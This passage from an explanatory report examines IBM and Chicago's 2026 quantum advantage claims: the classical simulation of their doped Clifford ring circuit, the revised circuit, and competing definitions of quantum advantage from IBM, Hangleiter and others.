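| 1–59 | 4,070 | 172 | 4% |
| 60–69 | 690 | 220 | 32% |
| 70 | 70 | 62 | 89% |

IBM and Chicago have not published the ring circuit's checks, but the positions of its 314 T gates are known. The last ten of the circuit's 73 layers contain 278 of them, and the first 50 layers contain only one.

An early T gate can affect the whole ring, but a late one can affect only nearby qubits, because a gate's influence spreads by at most one neighbor per layer. The late gate's extra qubit therefore connects to only a small part of the graph. Summing over this qubit takes the program a little longer, but the largest table doesn't have to grow.

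Qiu and colleagues express this as an upper limit on the width w of the best order. Cut the circuit at some layer, and sweep around the qubits in a fixed order. Then

w ≤ κ + e + 1 + g,

and w is never more than the number of data qubits. Here e is the largest entanglement, in bits, that the Clifford gates before the cut create between the qubits already swept and the rest, and g counts the later CZ gates that link those two groups. The early axis rank, κ, is the number of independent T gates before the cut. Traced back to the start of the circuit, each T gate corresponds to a pattern of input qubits, and gates are independent if none of their patterns is a combination of the others. The number of T gates after the cut doesn't appear in the formula.

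For the ring circuit, a cut after layer 52 gives 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56, far above the actual width of 36, so the formula estimates the work poorly. A more direct test supports the explanation better. The team moved some of the 314 T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, ignoring the checks, and searched again for the best order. In these quick searches, the width rose from 39 with the original positions to 54 with 36 early T gates. Each extra unit of width doubles the table, so the memory grew about 33,000 times although the number of T gates stayed the same. Six early T gates were enough to push the width past the program's limit of about 40.

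Planted-secret schemes had failed because the structure that made them checkable also helped attackers. An earlier experiment with error detection is a closer precedent. In 2024, Harvard researchers and the company QuEra reported a 48-qubit computation in an error-detecting code and described it as approaching the limits of exact simulation. Maslov, Bravyi and colleagues (2024), in *Fast classical simulation of Harvard/QuEra IQP circuits*, computed one of its amplitudes in 0.0026 seconds, about a thousand times faster than the original team had.

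The Harvard code stored logical qubits in groups of three, which can be labeled red, green and blue, and every non-Clifford operation had to involve one qubit of each color. Fixing the 16 red qubits at 0 or 1 therefore turned the whole circuit into a Clifford circuit, so the program only had to add up the results of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, easy calculations. The ring circuit's checks restrict where non-Clifford gates can go, which also gave a classical program a shortcut.

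### Why the conflict is not a general law

Neither example proves that a circuit with good checks must be easy to simulate. Qiu and colleagues looked for such a rule and found counterexamples to the obvious versions.

The number of checks does not determine how many places are left for T gates. A single check that includes a flip on every qubit detects a sign reversal on any of them, so it allows no T gates at that point in the circuit, whereas any number of checks made only of sign reversals would allow T gates everywhere. Allowing T gates in many places does not necessarily weaken the certificate, because some circuits can hold any number of them with no loss of certified fidelity.

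The formula also requires the entanglement e to come from the same sweep around the qubits as g. It can fail completely if a designer uses the best order for the Clifford part alone. Qiu and colleagues construct circuits with one check and no early places for T gates in which the Clifford part has a width of 1 but the width of the full graph grows without limit. Other methods can simulate these circuits easily, so a large width doesn't prove that a circuit is hard to simulate.

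To see what happens in typical cases, the team generated random ring circuits with IBM's public software for finding checks. These are the averages for the first half of circuits with 64 qubits and 16 checks:

| Layers | Share of places allowed | Early axis rank, as a share of the number of qubits |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 64 | 6% | 0.97 |
| 96 | 0% | 0 |

In the 32-layer circuits, the checks don't reach the first half. With 64 layers, they rule out 94% of the places for T gates, but the T gates that remain are almost all independent, so the early axis rank hardly falls. In one 64-layer circuit, a longer search for better checks reduced the number of allowed places from 511 to 77, but the rank stayed at 64, the highest possible. With 96 layers, the first half has no allowed places for T gates.

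The conflict therefore seems to depend on the circuit's depth relative to its width. IBM's own circuits fit this pattern. The July line circuit had as many layers as qubits and 27 checks, and IBM and Chicago put T gates in nearly all of the 172 allowed places in its first 59 layers. The ring circuit had only 12 checks and almost no early T gates, but it had 14% more layers than qubits. The line's early T gates didn't protect it, because its open ends allowed a contraction whose speed didn't depend on how many there were.

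These results suggest that a ring with slightly fewer layers could have both strong checks and many early T gates. This is tentative because the random circuits came from one program whose settings may differ from IBM's, and the team did not run them on a quantum computer to measure their fidelity.

### The revised ring circuit

IBM and Chicago posted the revised ring circuit on 10 November, within a week of the classical submission for the ring circuit. According to Qiu and colleagues, the tracker entry describes the revision as a response to pressure from that submission.

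| | Ring circuit | Revised ring circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Data qubits | 64 | 64 |
| Checks | 12 | 7 |
| T gates in the first half | 1 | 35 |
| Early axis rank of the first half | 1 | 34 |
| Certified fidelity | At least 0.349 | At least 0.162 |
| Width of the best known order | 36 | 61 |

At a width of 61, the largest table would need about 18 million terabytes, so the November method can't simulate this circuit. The tradeoff was a certified fidelity less than half as high. Under Google's 2019 accounting, this also halves the number of correct samples a classical computer would need to produce.

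Having fewer checks probably explains much of the drop in fidelity. A run with so many errors that its check results are effectively random still passes all 12 checks about once in 4,096 tries, or once in 128 if there are only seven checks. IBM and Chicago kept about one in 2,600 runs of the ring circuit, so runs that passed by chance could make up around 60% of those accepted, which is consistent with the measured Clifford fidelity of 0.38.

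By the same reasoning, if errors occur independently, the share of accepted runs can't fall below 1/2^r for r checks, however large the circuit becomes. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the accepted runs eventually declines, rather than their number. Larger circuits would therefore need more checks or better gates to keep the same fidelity.

The revised circuit is consistent with the idea that IBM and Chicago had to give up some certified fidelity to include early T gates. But the two circuits use different checks, so comparing them can't show how much an early T gate lowers fidelity, or whether a better arrangement of checks could avoid the loss.

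The width of 61 is also only the best that one search found. For the ring circuit, Renaud found a width of 36, but the team could prove only that no order has a width below 10. Other methods might avoid the large table altogether. Qiu and colleagues suggest breaking the early T gates into sums of Clifford operations and using other techniques for the rest. The best known decomposition of t T gates has about 2^(0.396t) terms (Koch, 2026, *Classical Clifford+T Sampling without Computing Marginals*), or about 15,000 for 35 T gates. If each term took as long to process as a batch of amplitudes for the ring circuit, one sample would take about 20 hours on one graphics processor. This rough estimate assumes that the two techniques combine well, and T gates in the middle layers could make the method much slower. Still, that rate would be feasible on a large cluster, so the size of the table alone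 is weak evidence that the revised circuit is hard to simulate.

Koch's own contribution is a method that generates a sample by computing only two amplitudes for each T gate in the circuit. The method alone does not make circuits like these practical to simulate, because an amplitude with all 314 of the ring circuit's T gates would need about 2¹²⁴ terms. As of early December 2026, nobody is known to have simulated the revised ring circuit, and IBM is not known to have replied to the November paper in any other way.

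## What counts as quantum advantage, and whether it has arrived

Classical computers have reproduced IBM and Chicago's first two circuits, but nobody has found a fault in the fidelity certificates that came with them. Both experiments could still count as successes if quantum advantage means a trustworthy computation, but not if it means one that classical computers can't match. In August 2026, several websites reported that the field was shifting its focus from speed to proving that results can be trusted.

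### The press account of a shift

*Vom Tempo-Rekord zum Vertrauens-Beweis* (2026), or "From speed record to proof of trust", appeared on a German financial site. Its summary names first Google and then IBM, and says that the definition of proven quantum advantage is shifting. It is an advertisement for a company called Quantum X Labs, so it shows how marketers presented the news but has no authority on the physics. Two days after the July announcement, *Quantencomputer vor dem Durchbruch?* (2026), on the same site, had credited IBM with solving the "trust problem". TechSpot's *Researchers claim a major quantum computing breakthrough* (2026) attributed the breakthrough to "proving the answer was correct". This overstates the result, because a sampling task has no single correct answer and the certificate guaranteed a fidelity of only 0.284.

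Headlines still mentioned speed. In late September, *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) compared 19 seconds on an IBM machine with a possible century on a supercomputer. Earlier coverage of Google's Quantum Echoes, such as All About Industries' *Quantum Echoes*, had put "verifiable" and "13,000 times faster" in the same headline.

Concern about verification is also older than the press account suggests. Aram Harrow and Ashley Montanaro discussed it in 2017, two years before Google's first claim. For verification, Google's 2019 paper explicitly aimed to reach an XEB score too high for a classical computer to match with reasonable resources. The review *A Herculean task* (2023) called validation critical because new proposals may not have been thoroughly examined.

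IBM made validation a condition of quantum advantage. In June 2025, *A Framework for Quantum Advantage*, written by researchers at IBM and the French quantum computer maker Pasqal, set two requirements. Someone must be able to validate the output rigorously, and the quantum computer must be more efficient, cheaper or more accurate than classical computers alone. IBM repeated both requirements in its July 2026 statement. Once classical computers had matched the July line circuit and the ring circuit, neither experiment met IBM's own definition any longer, however good its certificate.

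The requirements also suit IBM's technology. Under the framework, rigorous error bars can come from fault-tolerant computing, proven forms of error mitigation, or error detection with post-selection. IBM's machines can already use the last two. Several random circuit sampling claims count as "unsubstantiated" under the framework because nobody had certified the samples. Other researchers needn't accept this standard. *Feature-map architecture, kernel concentration and benchmarking practice for quantum kernels* (2026), a study of quantum machine learning on breast cancer data, uses the framework as a checklist but describes it as a proposal, "not an adopted standard".

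### Rival definitions

*A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* (2025) has the most permissive definition, which counts any speedup over large conventional computers, even by a constant factor. *A Framework for Demonstrating Practical Quantum Advantage* (2023) requires a task with a scientific, industrial or societal use. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, requires a programmable machine that solves a task specified in advance. No classical computer of the time should be able to solve that task, and the gap in running time should grow with problem size.

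| Definition | Comparison with classical computers | Evidence that the output is right | Useful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Framework for Demonstrating Practical Quantum Advantage* | Faster or better than any existing system | Not part of the definition | Required |
| *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* | Faster than large conventional computers, by any margin | Not part of the definition | Not required |
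| *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* | More efficient, cheaper or more accurate | Required, with rigorous validation | Not one of the two requirements |
| Hangleiter | Beyond any machine of the time, with a growing gap | Required, to the standard of experimental physics | Not required |

*The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) lists five properties of an ideal quantum advantage. One is predictability, which means having good evidence that a quantum computer will do something fundamentally beyond classical machines once the necessary technology exists. Shor's factoring algorithm has this property. Mathematicians have proved that it works efficiently, and in decades of research no one has found a classical method to match it. On this view, the evidence for an advantage can be strong before anyone builds the machine, whereas the definitions in the table all require a machine that has done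 the task.

### Gambetta's yes and Hangleiter's yes

Jay Gambetta says the field is "firmly in the quantum advantage era", and IBM's case rests on the three July papers. But *IBM Lost $70 Billion in Market Value* (2026), published by Live in the Future, quotes a more cautious remark. At the time of the announcement, Gambetta reportedly told *Barron's* that "we're not claiming quantum advantage" and preferred the term "trusted computation". Live in the Future concludes that he was claiming only the validation half of IBM's definition. That is hard to reconcile with IBM's press release, in which he also says the computation was beyond the practical reach of classical computers. The release is better evidence of IBM's position than a secondhand quotation.

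Dominik Hangleiter also says quantum advantage has been achieved, but he means in random circuit sampling. When he informally asked other researchers whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage, fewer than half thought so. Many had dismissed Google's 2019 claim after classical computers simulated the experiment, and hadn't followed the larger experiments since. He wrote his paper partly to persuade them.

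A noisy machine doesn't sample from the ideal distribution, so he first asks what task it does perform. He answers that it samples from a state whose average fidelity over many random circuits is above some small value. He adds that the experimenters must be able to measure the same state in other bases, by applying different single-qubit gates just before the measurement.

Without this extra condition, someone flipping coins could claim to be sampling from a high-fidelity state. Suppose we start with the ideal state of the earlier two-qubit circuit with a T gate and make its four amplitudes equal in size without changing their phases. The new state has a fidelity of 0.85 with the ideal state, yet measuring it gives 00, 01, 10 and 11 equally often, just as two coin flips would. For a large random circuit, the corresponding fidelity is π/4, or about 0.79. Only measurements in another basis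 would reveal that the samples came from coin flips.

The same problem affects one comparison between IBM's hardware and the classical samples for the ring circuit. The classical fidelity of at least 0.908 describes a hypothetical state with the right output distribution. By that definition, coin flips would have a fidelity of about 0.79, well above the hardware's certified 0.349. The XEB scores are a fairer comparison, and they also favor the classical computer, at 1.009 to the hardware's 0.390.

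Hangleiter then argues that the machines did perform the task he defines. XEB is a reliable guide to fidelity when noise is weak enough. Google's first experiment was right at that noise limit, but its later ones were well within it. Each team also estimated its score in several ways, and the estimates agreed. Most importantly, researchers have since computed the ideal probabilities for the 2019 experiment, and the resulting score matched Google's original estimate within the margin of error. The extrapolation that IBM criticizes as a "proxy of a proxy" was therefore accurate in that case. Hangleiter uses the same phrase but defends the practice, arguing that physicists accepted the Higgs boson and gravitational waves on evidence that also depended on many layers of modeling.

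On difficulty, he points out that classical computers have matched only the 2019 experiment, though a Chinese one with 56 qubits is within reach. He thinks the strongest objection is that the theoretical evidence concerns nearly perfect samples, with fidelities of perhaps 90% or more, while the experiments reached about 0.1% on superconducting chips and 10% on trapped ions. He replies that even at these low fidelities a simulator seems to need extremely precise estimates of the ideal probabilities, and that years of effort have produced no efficient method. It is reasonable to infer this from failed attempts, but he concedes that nobody can yet make the argument formal.

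Another objection is that classical computers can efficiently simulate random circuits if the error rate per gate stays constant as the circuits grow. Hangleiter answers that engineers have reduced error rates while building larger machines, and he expects error correction to continue the trend. The experiments since 2019 support him so far, because their fidelities stayed around 0.1% or higher as the circuits grew.

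Hangleiter compares the current state of quantum advantage with the Bell tests of the 1980s. Those experiments on entangled particles contradicted theories in which each particle carries predetermined results and nothing influences it faster than light. The early tests left loopholes that allowed contrived explanations, and physicists closed those loopholes one by one. Hangleiter finds it hard to believe that anyone would now say the early tests failed. He thinks quantum advantage has similar loopholes in verification and in scaling to larger machines.

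Comparing quantum advantage experiments to Bell tests works better for verification than for classical difficulty. A Bell test checks measurements against a mathematically proven limit that no local hidden-variable theory can exceed. The classical benchmark in an advantage experiment is only the best known method, so a better one can reverse the result even if the experiment had no flaws.

Gambetta and Hangleiter both say quantum advantage has arrived, but their arguments don't support each other. Gambetta co-wrote the framework that rejects random circuit sampling as unsubstantiated. In the 3 December 2026 version of his paper, Hangleiter writes that the practical advantage of IBM and Chicago's experiment "remains outstanding", meaning that they have yet to demonstrate it. He cites the August simulation and notes that the experimenters responded by slightly modifying the circuit.

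### Eisert's gradual view and Ivezic's doubts

Ivezic reports that Jens Eisert, a physicist at the Free University of Berlin, sees establishing quantum advantage as a continuing process of building confidence, with no single threshold. His view fits the events of 2026, because the same August calculation raised confidence in IBM and Chicago's certificate and destroyed confidence in the circuit's difficulty. But it gives no rule for deciding when confidence is high enough to announce an advantage.

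Ivezic was skeptical from the day of the announcement. He accepted that all three papers made progress on verification, but objected that IBM had merged three levels of evidence into one story about a new era. The Chicago paper explicitly claims advantage, the Qedma paper claims to go beyond the classical simulations its team considered, and the Algorithmiq paper offers a way to decide which result deserves the most trust. According to Ivezic, Hangleiter made a similar point to *IEEE Spectrum*. Hangleiter said the Qedma and Algorithmiq papers essentially claim that their results seem hard to simulate, and he considered that appropriate.

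Ivezic concluded that researchers now had better tools for building and testing "credible advantage candidates". That description has proved more accurate than Gambetta's, because classical computers have since matched two of the candidates.

### Whether a later classical match cancels a claim

*A Framework for Quantum Advantage* treats each claim as a hypothesis that others should try to refute. It predicts a series of increasingly strong demonstrations and says that a later classical success "should not be viewed as a failure". *A Review and Collection of Metrics and Benchmarks for Quantum Computers* likewise judges a claim against the best classical methods and hardware available at the time. On this reading, a claim can be true when it is made even if classical computers catch up a year later.

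Google's 2019 claim may have been true in this sense. Researchers had to develop better algorithms before a classical computer could match the result two years later, and Hangleiter says that matching the samples now takes only minutes. By contrast, the August simulation of the July line circuit relied on a known technique and existing hardware, so IBM's claim about the circuit was probably wrong when IBM made it.

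IBM's own framework recommends caution until classical methods have had "adequate opportunity" to challenge a claim. Ivezic notes that the doped Clifford problem was posted on the Quantum Advantage Tracker on 9 July, three weeks before the announcement. He credits IBM for inviting challenges in advance, which Google had not done in 2019. But three weeks was evidently too short, since the successful challenge came in August.

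The framework doesn't set a minimum period, and Hangleiter admits that "hard in practice" is a vague standard because it depends on how long people have had to try. He relies on scaling to make up for this. If the classical runtime grows exponentially, experimenters can regain a lost lead with a somewhat larger circuit. He adds that scaling alone isn't enough, because by that standard an experiment on five qubits would already demonstrate advantage.

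A faster simulation of one random circuit experiment would therefore not change Hangleiter's verdict, but an efficient classical algorithm for noisy random circuits would. He would also consider a method major progress if its computational requirements didn't grow exponentially with the size of the best cut through the circuit, or if it benefited more from low fidelity than today's methods do.

Gambetta's claim about an era is harder to refute because it doesn't depend on any single circuit. But if researchers using classical computers sampled the revised ring circuit and reproduced the Qedma and Algorithmiq results, none of the July papers would support his claim. Skeptics would have more reason to trust the revised circuit if people outside the project made sustained attempts to simulate it classically and failed, particularly if they combined different methods.

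### Whether a device-dependent certificate counts as verification

Hangleiter counts a certificate like IBM and Chicago's as verification for people who trust the laboratory, but not for customers who rent a remote machine from a stranger. He cites the experiment as proof that verification is already feasible for people who trust the laboratory.

IBM's certificate, like the extrapolations used for random circuit sampling, starts from a simpler circuit and depends on assumptions about noise, although IBM distinguishes sharply between the two. IBM's simpler Clifford circuit closely matches the hard one, which makes the inference from one to the other safer, but it is still an extrapolation. Anyone who accepts the certificate therefore has less reason to reject all evidence from extrapolation.

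*A Framework for Quantum Advantage* acknowledges that formal guarantees rest on assumptions, such as accurate noise models, that experimenters must check separately. Anyone who accepts the certificate under these assumptions should change their mind if a circuit's measured fidelity is below its certified bound, or if researchers find realistic noise that damages the hard circuit but barely affects the Clifford one. The August score for the July line circuit could have revealed a large failure of this kind, but did not.

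Stricter skeptics want evidence from the output strings alone. For random circuits, this means quantum computers must outscore the programs that imitate them. Hangleiter estimates that, on circuits like those of Google and the Chinese team, the best efficient imitation loses about 33 to 39% of its score with each added layer, while the experiments lost about 18 to 33%. The quantum computers are ahead, but a modest improvement in the imitation could close the gap. The scores would then no longer be evidence of quantum advantage, but this would not affect the argument from fidelity, which also uses what experimenters know about the noise.

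Some tests of the strings are weaker still because they check only the general statistics of random circuits. Ivezic describes a July 2026 preprint by Oh with an algorithm that reproduces those statistics without simulating any particular circuit, which is a good reason to distrust such tests. As Ivezic notes, the algorithm doesn't directly address doped Clifford sampling, where the certificate comes from measurements of a specific circuit.

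Google's meaning of "verifiable" falls between these positions because a second quantum computer could check an average such as the one in Quantum Echoes. That would satisfy people who distrust one company's hardware, but not people who distrust quantum computers in general. Convincing the second group would require a test that a classical computer can check, with a planted secret that outsiders have tried and failed to find.

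### Whether the task has to be useful

The introduction to *A Framework for Quantum Advantage* describes advantage as a lead on "practical, real-world computational tasks", but the paper's two formal requirements don't mention usefulness. IBM's public statements also vary in whether they link advantage to usefulness. PostQuantum's *IBM’s Quantum Advantage Claim* (2026) reported that IBM chief executive Arvind Krishna told investors in late April to expect the first examples of advantage from IBM's partners in 2026. PostQuantum took this to mean advantage on practical tasks. A May 2026 update to IBM's *The dawn of quantum advantage* (2025) says partners are proving that "useful quantum is here, now".

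After the July announcement, *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reported IBM's claim to have outpaced classical machines in "useful computations" in all three experiments. Calling all three useful blurs an important difference between them. The Qedma and Algorithmiq experiments simulate physical systems, and Ivezic agrees that they address legitimate scientific questions, whereas doped Clifford sampling, like random circuit sampling, produces strings chosen for being hard to reproduce. Ivezic found no commercially useful speedup in any of the three papers. In November, *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry* (Vellante, 2026) still described industrial usefulness as a race under way.

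Hangleiter calls random circuit sampling nearly useless but doesn't think this counts against it. In his account, advantage experiments test whether quantum mechanics still holds in very complex systems and whether correlated noise destroys any computational benefit. An artificial task suits this purpose because researchers can make it as easy as possible for a noisy quantum computer and as hard as possible for a classical one. The results are little help to someone deciding whether to buy a quantum computer.

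Useful tasks also bring difficulties that artificial ones avoid. The breast cancer study notes that loading ordinary data into a quantum computer takes time proportional to the number of records, whatever circuit follows, so its researchers could look only for an advantage in accuracy. They also note that IBM and Pasqal's framework doesn't cover how to make statistical inferences about claims of advantage in machine learning. Under a definition that requires usefulness, a quantum computer would have to beat the best classical approach on a whole job, including preparing the data. Sampling the revised ring circuit would not meet that standard even if no classical computer ever matched it.

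### Why the results don't affect code-breaking timelines

Settling these disputes would not bring code-breaking quantum computers closer. Breaking real encryption takes billions of logical gates, and Hangleiter says today's processors can run only a few thousand gates before noise hides the signal. Even the machines with 100 logical qubits that he hopes to see next would be far too small.

Running the July method for longer wouldn't close this gap, because a calculation with a billion gates would practically never finish without a fault. Ivezic therefore sees no technical reason to revise forecasts of when quantum computers will break today's encryption, or to change plans for replacing it. He adds that in many sectors, regulators, government policy and customers' contracts already set the deadlines for that work.
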